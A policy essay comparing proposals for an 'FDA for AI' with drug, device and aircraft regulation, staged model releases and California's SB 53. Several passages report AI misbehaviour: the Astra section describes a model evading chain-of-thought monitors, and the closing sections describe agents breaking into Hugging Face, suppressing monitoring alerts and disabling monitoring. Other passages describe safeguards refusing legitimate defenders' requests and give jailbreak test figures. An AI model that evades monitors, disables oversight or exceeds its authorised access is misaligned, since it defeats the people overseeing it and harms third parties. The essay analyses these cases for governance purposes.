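An authority can also do harm by keeping a useful drug from patients. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects abroad, Congress required companies to show that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Far fewer new drugs reached the American market afterward, and the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law had harmed patients overall, because the loss of good drugs outweighed the benefit of keeping out useless ones. But new drugs also became scarcer in other countries, so the law may have caused only part of the decline.

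Since 1992 the FDA has sped up drug review by charging companies fees, hiring more reviewers with the money and working to deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster access was worth 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most about 56,000. The estimate for faster access is an economic benefit converted into years of life, so it is less reliable than a count of patients saved.

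Downing and colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved close to its deadline had more safety events later, but those it reviewed in under 200 days had fewer, according to Pharmacy Times' *Drug Safety Concerns Often Noted After Receiving FDA Approval*. The results therefore don't show that a quick review is dangerous in itself. Perhaps reviewers finish early when the evidence is clear and hurry to meet the deadline when it isn't.

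The FDA sometimes deliberately accepts more uncertainty. Under accelerated approval, it lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease on early evidence, such as a shrinking tumour, and expects further trials to confirm the benefit. Someone with a fatal cancer may reasonably accept much more risk than someone with a minor condition. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* found that 36 of the 52 new cancer drugs approved this way from 2011 to 2020 (69%) had a later safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. This figure isn't directly comparable with Downing's 32%, because it includes more routine warnings. Safety problems led to only two withdrawals.

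### Medical devices and the similarity test

The FDA has two main routes for medical devices. Premarket approval requires clinical testing and inspections. The other, 510(k) clearance, requires the manufacturer to show that its device is similar to one already on sale. The FDA intends this route for devices of low or moderate risk.

In *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process* (2011), Zuckerman and colleagues examined the 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA thought could involve serious health problems or death. Eighty of the devices (71%) had come through 510(k) clearance, 21 (19%) had full approval, and eight were exempt from review. They concluded that the system needed reform.

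These percentages make clearance look worse than it is. The FDA gave only about 1% of devices the full review, as HMP Global Learning Network notes, so fully approved devices were heavily over-represented among the recalls, as expected given that the FDA reserves full approval for the riskiest products. Serious recalls were also rare. Maisel counts 48,402 clearances from 1996 to 2009 in *510(k) Premarket Notification Analysis of FDA Recall Data*, or about 3,460 a year, so sixteen serious recalls a year is roughly one for every 200 clearances.

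The recalls show that the FDA sometimes misjudged which devices were dangerous. Clearance depends on a forecast that a new device will behave like a similar older one, which is usually right for a syringe or a hospital bed. Relying on such a forecast would be much riskier for AI models. A developer could have presented GPT-6 Astra as similar to GPT-5.6 Sol, which would have hidden the difference in their cyberattack skills.

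### Approving changes in advance

Software creates another problem for device approval, because manufacturers keep changing it. When hospitals buy a new type of scanner, for example, a company might want to retrain a program that detects tumours in scans. If manufacturers had to apply for approval again for every change, patients would often be using an outdated version.

The FDA therefore accepts predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and how they could affect safety (FDA, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2025). The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024).

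In the tumour example, the plan could allow retraining on images from new scanners, as long as the program still found at least as many tumours in a fixed set of test scans. Neither the company nor the FDA would have to predict exactly how the retrained program would perform, because a failed test would stop the update. But they would have to foresee what kind of change the company will want and which test would reveal a problem. A general-purpose AI model could have such a plan for routine updates, but the plan would be less useful if further training gave the model an ability that nobody had thought to test.

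### The Boeing 737 MAX

Before an airline can carry passengers in a new type of aircraft, an aviation authority has to approve the design, a step called type certification. The manufacturer must show through analysis, tests or both that the design meets the safety rules. This includes listing possible failures, judging how serious each would be and showing that the serious ones are unlikely enough.

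The 737 MAX was a new version of an older Boeing aircraft. Its larger engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS acted when a sensor measured too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In the original design, a false reading from one sensor was enough to activate it.

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. It rated the hazard "major", two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it promptly. It had pilots try this in a simulator, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a report by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). But Boeing simulated only the movement of the tail, not the sensor failure that might cause it. In a real failure,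 the control column also shook and the crew received warnings about airspeed and altitude, so they had to deal with several problems at once. The NTSB found that guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the aircraft, allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions without clear direction on multiple alerts.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea after a sensor gave false readings, killing all 189 people on board. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault, switched off the automatic movement of the tail and landed safely, so the assumption about pilots held for only one of the two crews.

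Surveillance worked far more quickly here than it did for Vioxx. American operators must report accidents and certain serious malfunctions to the NTSB immediately, and international rules give the country where an aircraft was designed a role in investigations abroad. Crashes are hard to overlook, and flight recorders help investigators find the cause. Nine days after the accident, the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the symptoms of a false sensor reading and told pilots to switch off the automatic tail movement and leave it off.

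The FAA had learned of the fault quickly, but its remedy relied on pilots to react correctly under pressure. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after another false reading, killing 157 people. The flight data suggest that the crew did switch off the automatic movement but later switched it back on while struggling to hold the nose up. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March, after several other countries had done so, and did not let it fly again until November 2020.

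Boeing meanwhile changed the MCAS software so that it would compare both sensors, could not operate if they differed by 5.5 degrees or more, and would normally activate only once, according to Shepardson (2019). The new design relied much less on predicting human behaviour. Grounding the aircraft in November 2018 would have been expensive for airlines and might have looked excessive after a single crash, but it would have prevented the second.

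### Would an FDA for AI work?

Supporters of an FDA for AI can point out that drug approval makes companies produce evidence, because they have to pay for large trials and show the results to sceptical reviewers before they can sell a drug. Even the trial that exposed Vioxx's dangers began as an attempt to find new uses for it. An AI developer that needed permission to release a model would similarly have a strong reason to test it well and let outsiders see the results. Any further comparison depends on several conditions that hold for most drugs but only partly for AI.

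The FDA approves a drug for a defined use, though doctors may prescribe it for others. It can accept a dangerous cancer drug and refuse an equally dangerous painkiller because it knows what each is for. A general-purpose model has no single use to weigh its risks against. The same model may help one person find a flaw in a hospital's software and another person exploit it. A regulator could ask narrower questions, such as whether a model gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, but those questions would cover only the dangers it had already thought of.

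A drug is also a stable product. Every Vioxx tablet of a given strength contained the same dose, so a trial of some tablets gave evidence about all of them. An AI model can gain abilities after approval, through updates or new tools. Change control plans would help with the developer's updates, but less with what customers build around the model, unless the approval also covered the tools customers may use.

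Finding a measurable outcome is perhaps the hardest part, because nobody can run a trial that counts catastrophic cyberattacks the way doctors count heart attacks. Regulators would have to test what a model can do and infer the harm from that, much as the FDA infers a benefit from a shrinking tumour under accelerated approval. For cancer drugs, later trials can check the inference.

The rule of three is also less reassuring for AI. If testers make 3,000 attempts to get dangerous instructions from a model and all of them fail, the upper bound on the success rate is about 1 in 1,000 for attempts of the same kind. But attackers, unlike patients in a drug trial, are trying to cause harm and look for requests that testers missed. They can also keep trying. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

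Finally, the FDA and the FAA can rely on products being withdrawn after approval. Pharmacies could stop selling Vioxx, and airlines could ground their aircraft. A developer can't recall an open-weight model, so regulators would have to get its approval right the first time, and experience with drugs suggests they shouldn't count on doing so.

The conditions are easier to meet for narrow AI products. A program that detects tumours has a defined use and a measurable error rate, and the FDA already reviews such software. For general-purpose models, the most useful part of the drug system may be its phased trials, in which a few dozen people take a new drug before thousands do. This limits the damage from a wrong forecast, and a developer can similarly release models in stages without waiting for a licensing law.

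## Staged release, from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

A staged release works much like a phased drug trial. The developer gives a small group access to a model, watches what happens, and then decides whether to widen, maintain or narrow access. Each stage adds users, kinds of use and time, any of which may reveal a capability or harm that the developer's own tests missed.

The developer can stage a release without knowing in advance what the model will do, but it has to assume that early users will run into the important problems, that somebody will notice, and that the damage up to that point will be bearable. Stages have no standard length. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) estimates that serious research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

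### What a stage can detect

Suppose a model causes a certain harm once in 100,000 sessions and the sessions are independent. The chance that the harm occurs at least once in n sessions is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^n, which is about 9.5% for 10,000 sessions and about 95% for 300,000. The second figure is in line with the rule of three for drug trials.

The developer learns only from the cases it recognises, so the table also shows what happens if it recognises one case in ten.

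| Sessions in the stage | Chance that the harm occurs | Chance that the developer notices it |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 300,000 | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

If 50 organisations each run 100 sessions a day, they need 60 days to reach 300,000 sessions, while a million people running one session a day need about seven hours. A small stage is therefore a slow way to find a rare harm, though skilled testers who look for trouble may find it sooner. It works much better for common problems, since a harm that occurs once in 1,000 sessions would almost certainly appear among the 50 organisations on the first day.

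When a harm is rare, a small stage helps mainly by limiting how many more cases follow the first. Suppose the developer needs a week to confirm the harm and respond. In that week, the 50 organisations would run another 35,000 sessions, probably without a second case, while the million users would run seven million, with about 70 more cases.

### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs of text. The company worried that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or flood social media with abuse. It had built the model in four sizes, which it released one at a time over nine months, as Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) describe in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. The smallest, with 124 million parameters, came out in February, followed by the 355-million version in May,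 the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in progressively larger versions, each of which anyone could download. It couldn't withdraw a version after releasing it, though it could still postpone the next one. OpenAI hoped to learn from the smaller models what people might do with the larger ones. This approach assumes that new dangers don't suddenly appear at larger sizes, so OpenAI also let outside researchers study the larger models before their release.

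Four institutions took part, after what Solaiman and colleagues call extensive negotiation over the legal terms. Cornell University studied whether people believed the generated text. A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute looked at how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin examined whether software could still recognise the text after the model had been retrained on a specialised subject.

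The Cornell researchers found that 72% of readers in one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. OpenAI wrote in August that such results made it more cautious. But when the researchers had people rate the text's credibility on a ten-point scale, the gains shrank as the models grew. The three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. In November, OpenAI cited the small gain between the two largest versions as a reason to release the full model.

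The Middlebury researchers showed that they could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company thought a working system might need at least 99.9% accuracy. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human writing would mislabel 50,000 of every million human-written posts.

OpenAI also watched online forums for signs of misuse. People there discussed misusing the model, but they showed little technical skill, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. The company found no strong evidence of actual misuse, though Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that sophisticated criminals and states are much harder to observe. After nine months of monitoring, it was still unclear whether the model was fairly harmless, the delay had helped, or the most capable abusers had stayed out of sight.

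Some researchers objected that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger and making its work harder to check. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) mocked the claim of danger when the final version came out. The more practical objection was that other people could build the same thing. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. A student in Munich decided against publishing his version after talking to other researchers, while two students at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that it could be done. Nvidia had trained a similar model more than five times as large.

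By November other developers had released larger language models than GPT-2, so the last delay can't have protected the public much. OpenAI finished its schedule anyway, mainly to give the field an example of a complete staged release. Solaiman and colleagues write that before announcing GPT-2, OpenAI didn't know whether or how quickly other laboratories would develop and publish similar systems. Staging had reduced the need to predict what GPT-2 would do, but its value still depended on predicting when competitors would release similar models.

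### Staging the users instead

Developers who run a model on their own servers can stage access by user. They can also monitor use, slow it down, change the safeguards or cut someone off, as Toh and Jain (2026) note in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. This works only while the weights stay private. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

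### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave the model to the partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software before attackers have similar tools. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page also mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and a commitment of up to $100 million in usage credits.

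This group had the model to itself for about eight weeks. In the first month, the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model.

The programme also showed that people are slow to fix the flaws the model finds. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers.

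| Flaws in open-source software by 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| High or critical in the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers, including 175 unchecked ones | 530 |
| Reported flaws known to be patched | 75 |

The maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported. The share was low partly because many reports were still within the usual 90 days before disclosure, and Anthropic probably missed some unannounced patches. But a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Testing the model before release could have shown how fast it finds flaws, but it could hardly have shown how fast volunteers would fix them.

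On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Anthropic did not consider the model safe enough for general use when it expanded the programme. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, anyone else had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. It expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without such safeguards, and wanted more defenders to be ready. Lessons from the first partners influenced the programme, but this forecast made the expansion urgent.

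The US government later interrupted access to the next version, Claude Mythos 5, through an export-control directive. Anthropic restored access for some US organisations once the government approved. By November the company had divided access more permanently. Vetted security teams and life scientists can apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2, while the general public gets Claude Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, both use the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas.

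### GPT-6 Astra and its access tiers

OpenAI opened GPT-6 Astra to the public much faster but withheld some of its capabilities. The company had delayed some of the model's development and release for several weeks after finding that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that on 3 September OpenAI gave Astra to selected organisations in Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders, and promised it to paying ChatGPT users and software developers "in the coming days". Hindustan Times' *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 astra model with cyber guardrails* reports that both versions had safeguards against use of the strongest cyber functions.

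Only a small group of "alpha testers" had full access to those functions. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but the company declined to name the organisations. Together with the two Daybreak tiers that OpenAI had introduced in August, this gave the following arrangement:

| Users | What they could use in autumn 2026 |
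|---|---|
| Paying ChatGPT users and software developers | Astra with cyber safeguards |
| Approved defenders in Daybreak Blue | General-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work |
| Approved specialists in Daybreak Red | Models trained for cybersecurity |
| Alpha testers | Astra with its full cyber capabilities |

The tiers make a large difference to what a user can do. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models completed requests involving advanced techniques, such as getting around a login or building a chain of exploits. The ordinary version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, and the Daybreak Blue version completed 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol trained for specialists in Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%.

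OpenAI based its decision on when to launch Astra more on tests of the safeguards than on experience with early users. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. Some requests still got past the model's refusals, so OpenAI also relied on separate filters and monitoring. If these fail, many more people could exploit the failure under a wide release than under Glasswing.

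The stage for selected organisations lasted only a few days, which is long enough to find frequent faults, such as a safeguard that keeps blocking ordinary work, but too short to learn much about rare harms. The alpha test of the strongest cyber functions had no fixed end. OpenAI told Fortune that it would widen access once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration" and could help defenders while reducing the risks. The company gave no number or published test, so outsiders can't tell what evidence would satisfy that condition.

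On 5 November, nine weeks after Astra's launch, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that, according to OpenAI, the model had found at least 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox. The new safeguards included stricter identity checks and more monitoring for misbehaviour.

Developers learn from each stage of a release by monitoring the model, and Astra may make this harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company uses tools to check all of the model's external work for unauthorised behaviour, partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before acting. Astra controls this text better than Sol did, and it could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall.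 Still, if a model can hide its misbehaviour, a stage with no detected problems is weaker evidence that the next one will be safe.

### What early users cannot show

The organisations in Glasswing have security staff and good reasons to use the model responsibly. Their experience shows how much the model helps defenders, but it gives little evidence of what a criminal would try or how an isolated teenager would use it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends having a neutral third party choose the early users, partly to cover a wider range of uses.

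Slow harms are also easy to miss. The heart risk from Vioxx may have appeared only after 18 months of use, though the trial data are consistent with an earlier start too. If a chatbot harmed heavy users only after a year, neither eight weeks with selected companies nor a few days with selected customers would reveal it. A larger group wouldn't help, because nobody in it would have used the model for long enough.

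Competition makes long stages harder to maintain. GPT-2's delay lost much of its purpose when others built similar models, and Anthropic expected to be ahead for no more than a year. Companies also face commercial pressure to release sooner. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said releasing Astra had taken longer than the company hoped.

Finally, a model can do damage before anyone outside the company uses it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Staging customer access, on any schedule, would not have prevented that. OpenAI has since added stricter isolation and monitoring, and an alignment evaluation that can stop its staff from using a model. In effect, internal use has become the first stage of release, but the public depends on the company to report what happens during it.

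### Who gets access, and who decides

Restricting a model leaves some defenders without a tool that could protect them. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities. After its June expansion, Glasswing had about 200 members, at most 0.1% of that number. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that advanced models often refuse legitimate requests from defenders who do have access. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might even interrupt work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

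This drawback grows as open-weight models catch up. Some security researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Recent open models trailed by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. If a stage lasts longer than that, attackers may have capabilities that the excluded defenders still lack. The developer therefore has to predict how long its lead will last, even if it settles every other question through experience.

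The companies also gain considerable power by choosing who gets access. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, were among Glasswing's launch partners, and a smaller competitor without access may have lost business to them. According to Fortune, OpenAI regards sales to cyber defenders as a critical source of revenue, so it has a commercial interest in which of them it trusts. Its refusal to name the alpha testers makes favouritism hard to detect. OpenAI has also committed $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months for local governments, community banks, nonprofits and others. This helps those who could not afford the tools, but OpenAI still decides who qualifies.

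Early testers may also hesitate to criticise a company that can take away their access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes a neutral "staged release board", or federal auditors, to reduce this reluctance. Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to decide which users get which capabilities. They consider developers' decisions fast but unverified, and legal thresholds authoritative but slow and coarse. An independent board would need to work quickly, because a months-long review could use up most of the time in which restricting access gives defenders an advantage.

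## California's transparency and reporting law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers to explain how they manage the most serious risks and to report certain incidents to the state, but they don't need the state's permission to train or release a model. The state can therefore learn a good deal about frontier models without deciding who may use them. Governor Newsom signed the act in September 2025, a year after he vetoed the stricter SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

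### What companies have to disclose

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) classifies a company as a "frontier developer" once it starts training a general-purpose model that will take more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, defined as those that had more than $500 million in revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year.

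| What the developer provides | Which developers | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety framework | Large | Yearly review, with 30 days to publish a material change | The public |
| Basic facts about a model, such as its intended uses | All | By the time of release | The public |
| A summary of risk assessments and outside testing | Large | By the time of release | The public |
| A summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | Large | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services |
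| Notice of a critical safety incident | All | Within 15 days of discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| Notice of an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All | Within 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |

Each large developer chooses the capability thresholds in its framework and must explain how it tests for them, which safeguards they trigger, how it protects unreleased weights and how it uses outside evaluators. The framework must also cover the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty, so the framework works rather like an enforceable if-then commitment. But the developer can weaken the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so SB 53 would not prevent a change like version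 3.0 of Anthropic's policy.

The law covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

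Critical safety incidents include harm from such a catastrophe, and death or injury caused by stolen weights or loss of control of a model. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

Employees may know that a company's published account is wrong, so SB 53 protects those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to the employee who made the report. If an employee shows that they were punished partly because of a report, the company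 must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Staff in other jobs must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Large developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and a much smaller share for OpenAI or Anthropic. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, although they also have to report incidents.

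### Why disclosure came first

In his veto of SB 1047, Newsom asked for regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. He then commissioned the California report, in which Bommasani and colleagues argue that the science of evaluating AI is still immature and that the public lacks basic information about how companies develop and test their models. They therefore recommend rules that help officials write better rules later, which they call "evidence-generating policy".

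Under this approach, companies must first publish how they handle risk. Outside evaluators and whistleblowers help others check these claims. Reports of harm then show officials whether existing agencies need more power to deal with the problems. Bommasani and colleagues don't suggest that the state do nothing in the meantime, because early choices can be hard to reverse. Three weeks after their report came out, Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he had expanded SB 53 to reflect its recommendations.

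### Disclosure as a low-regret policy

A low-regret policy is one whose downsides are acceptable however capabilities develop. The table compares a disclosure requirement with a licensing requirement and with no rule.

| Policy | Slow growth | Steady growth | Sudden growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Companies write some reports that nobody needs | Officials can follow new risks and prepare rules | Officials may get an early warning but can't stop the model |
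| Licence | Harmless models wait for approval | Officials can stop dangerous models if the trigger and tests keep up | Officials can stop a dangerous model if they test for the right danger |
| No rule | Nobody pays for compliance | Officials depend on what companies choose to publish | Officials may first learn of the danger from the damage |

Disclosure appears to cost less than having no rule. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, objected that SB 53 would take "significant time and resources" away from demonstrable harms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). Compliance costs have not yet been measured, but they can be roughly estimated. If five large developers each needed 20 full-time staff at $500,000 per person, each would pay $10 million a year, for a total of $50 million a year. The law would then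 break even if it prevented one billion-dollar incident every 20 years.

If capabilities jump and a licence would have kept a dangerous model off the market, the state may greatly regret requiring only a report. The low-regret argument therefore supports adopting disclosure soon, but it doesn't show that disclosure is enough.

SB 53 also depends on some foresight, because legislators had to choose the compute threshold in advance. If the threshold covers a harmless model, its developer writes an unnecessary report. If a small or distilled model is dangerous, the state may never receive a report about it, although the law encourages developers to report incidents with such models voluntarily. These errors are usually much less harmful than banning a harmless model or letting a dangerous one skip a required examination, but a missed report can still lead to serious harm if it would have been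 the only warning.

By 1 January 2027 and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It has to favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can check, and that companies can use to determine before training whether the law will apply. Only the Legislature can change the definitions. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that an earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General update them by regulation. The European Commission, by contrast, can change its compute threshold itself but has no deadline for doing so.

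### The first year

It is hard to tell how much companies published because of SB 53. The Legislature acknowledged in the law that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them disclosed enough. A developer can also put the required release report in a system card, a document many companies already publish with a new model. In February 2026 Wiener said it was too soon to judge the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

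The public learns even less from the incident notices, because the law exempts them from public records requests. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, combined information about them once a year. Its first report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

The best-known incident of the year fell outside the reporting duty. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold. The attack fell outside the law's definition because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The legislators had foreseen autonomous cyberattacks and loss of control, but they set the level of harm too high to cover incidents that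 serve as early warnings.

A later case comes closer to the clause on deception. In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This requires a notice only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the developer makes that judgement first.

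Attorney General Rob Bonta served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI on 1 October, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, neither of which applies only to AI. The state seeks a court order and $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation. It alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents but told investigators about more than 80. No court has ruled on these claims, and OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found.

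If the figures are right, investigators learned of about three times as many incidents as the public did. This suggests that a reporting law needs a broad definition of an incident and officials who can demand more information. Hirst and Hossain note in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Bonta's office has also planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

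### Can the state act on what it learns?

SB 53 gives officials no power to stop a dangerous model, so a company can report a serious risk and release the model anyway. Critics can reasonably call disclosure weak for this reason. The law does let the Attorney General penalise a large developer for hiding an incident, misleading the public or ignoring its own framework, and published reports can also help legislators decide which powers to add. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) defend the law as a first step that can inform later legislation, but they want California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and to prepare for fully automated AI research.

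A panel that Newsom convened after the summer's attacks has proposed much stronger rules. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the panel wants the state to be able to order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. Companies would have to report a critical incident within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. The panel also wants companies to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. The evidence behind these proposals came largely from Hugging Face, the AI companies' own statements and journalists, so it doesn't show that SB 53's reporting system worked.

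### Vague frameworks and independent checks

SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover but doesn't say how good the safeguards have to be. A company could write only that it will take "appropriate measures." The penalty for breaking a framework may even encourage vagueness, because a company that commits to less is less likely to violate its framework. The ban on materially false statements helps against lies, but less against vague statements, which are hard to prove false.

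Independent audits could make vague promises easier to challenge. SB 1047 would have required them annually, but SB 53 left them out, according to ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that Newsom's panel now wants the state to set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. In 2026, Newsom signed two laws that prepare for this by creating a system for independent verification organisations and a register of AI auditors.

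The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, so its law will depend less on companies' accounts of their own work.

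An auditor that needs the company's business may be reluctant to criticise it. Rif Saurous of METR told California senators that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI laboratories, according to CalMatters. The panel therefore suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to companies.

### Secrecy and delay

Published details about a model's safeguards can help attackers get around them. SB 53 allows developers to remove material that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety, national security or trade secrets. They must describe and justify what they remove as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. This is a sensible compromise, but companies could also use it to hide embarrassing information. An outsider would have to examine the full version to know whether the removals were necessary.

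The more serious political objection is that a government can keep asking for evidence to avoid acting. Stein and Harris (2025), in *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, compare Newsom's decision to commission a report after his veto with the delaying tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. They also criticise the report for avoiding the issue of legal liability, which would let injured people hold AI companies responsible.

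The charge is only partly fair, because California passed SB 53 about three months after the report. But the Legislature had already approved audits and a shutdown requirement in 2024, and Newsom's panel didn't recommend similar measures until November 2026, after the attacks. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom now wants lawmakers to pass his new proposals within 30 days, before he leaves office. An evidence-gathering law is less likely to become an excuse for delay if it also sets a deadline for legislators to decide what to do with the evidence. SB 53 sets a date for reviewing who has to report, but no date for deciding whether reports are enough.

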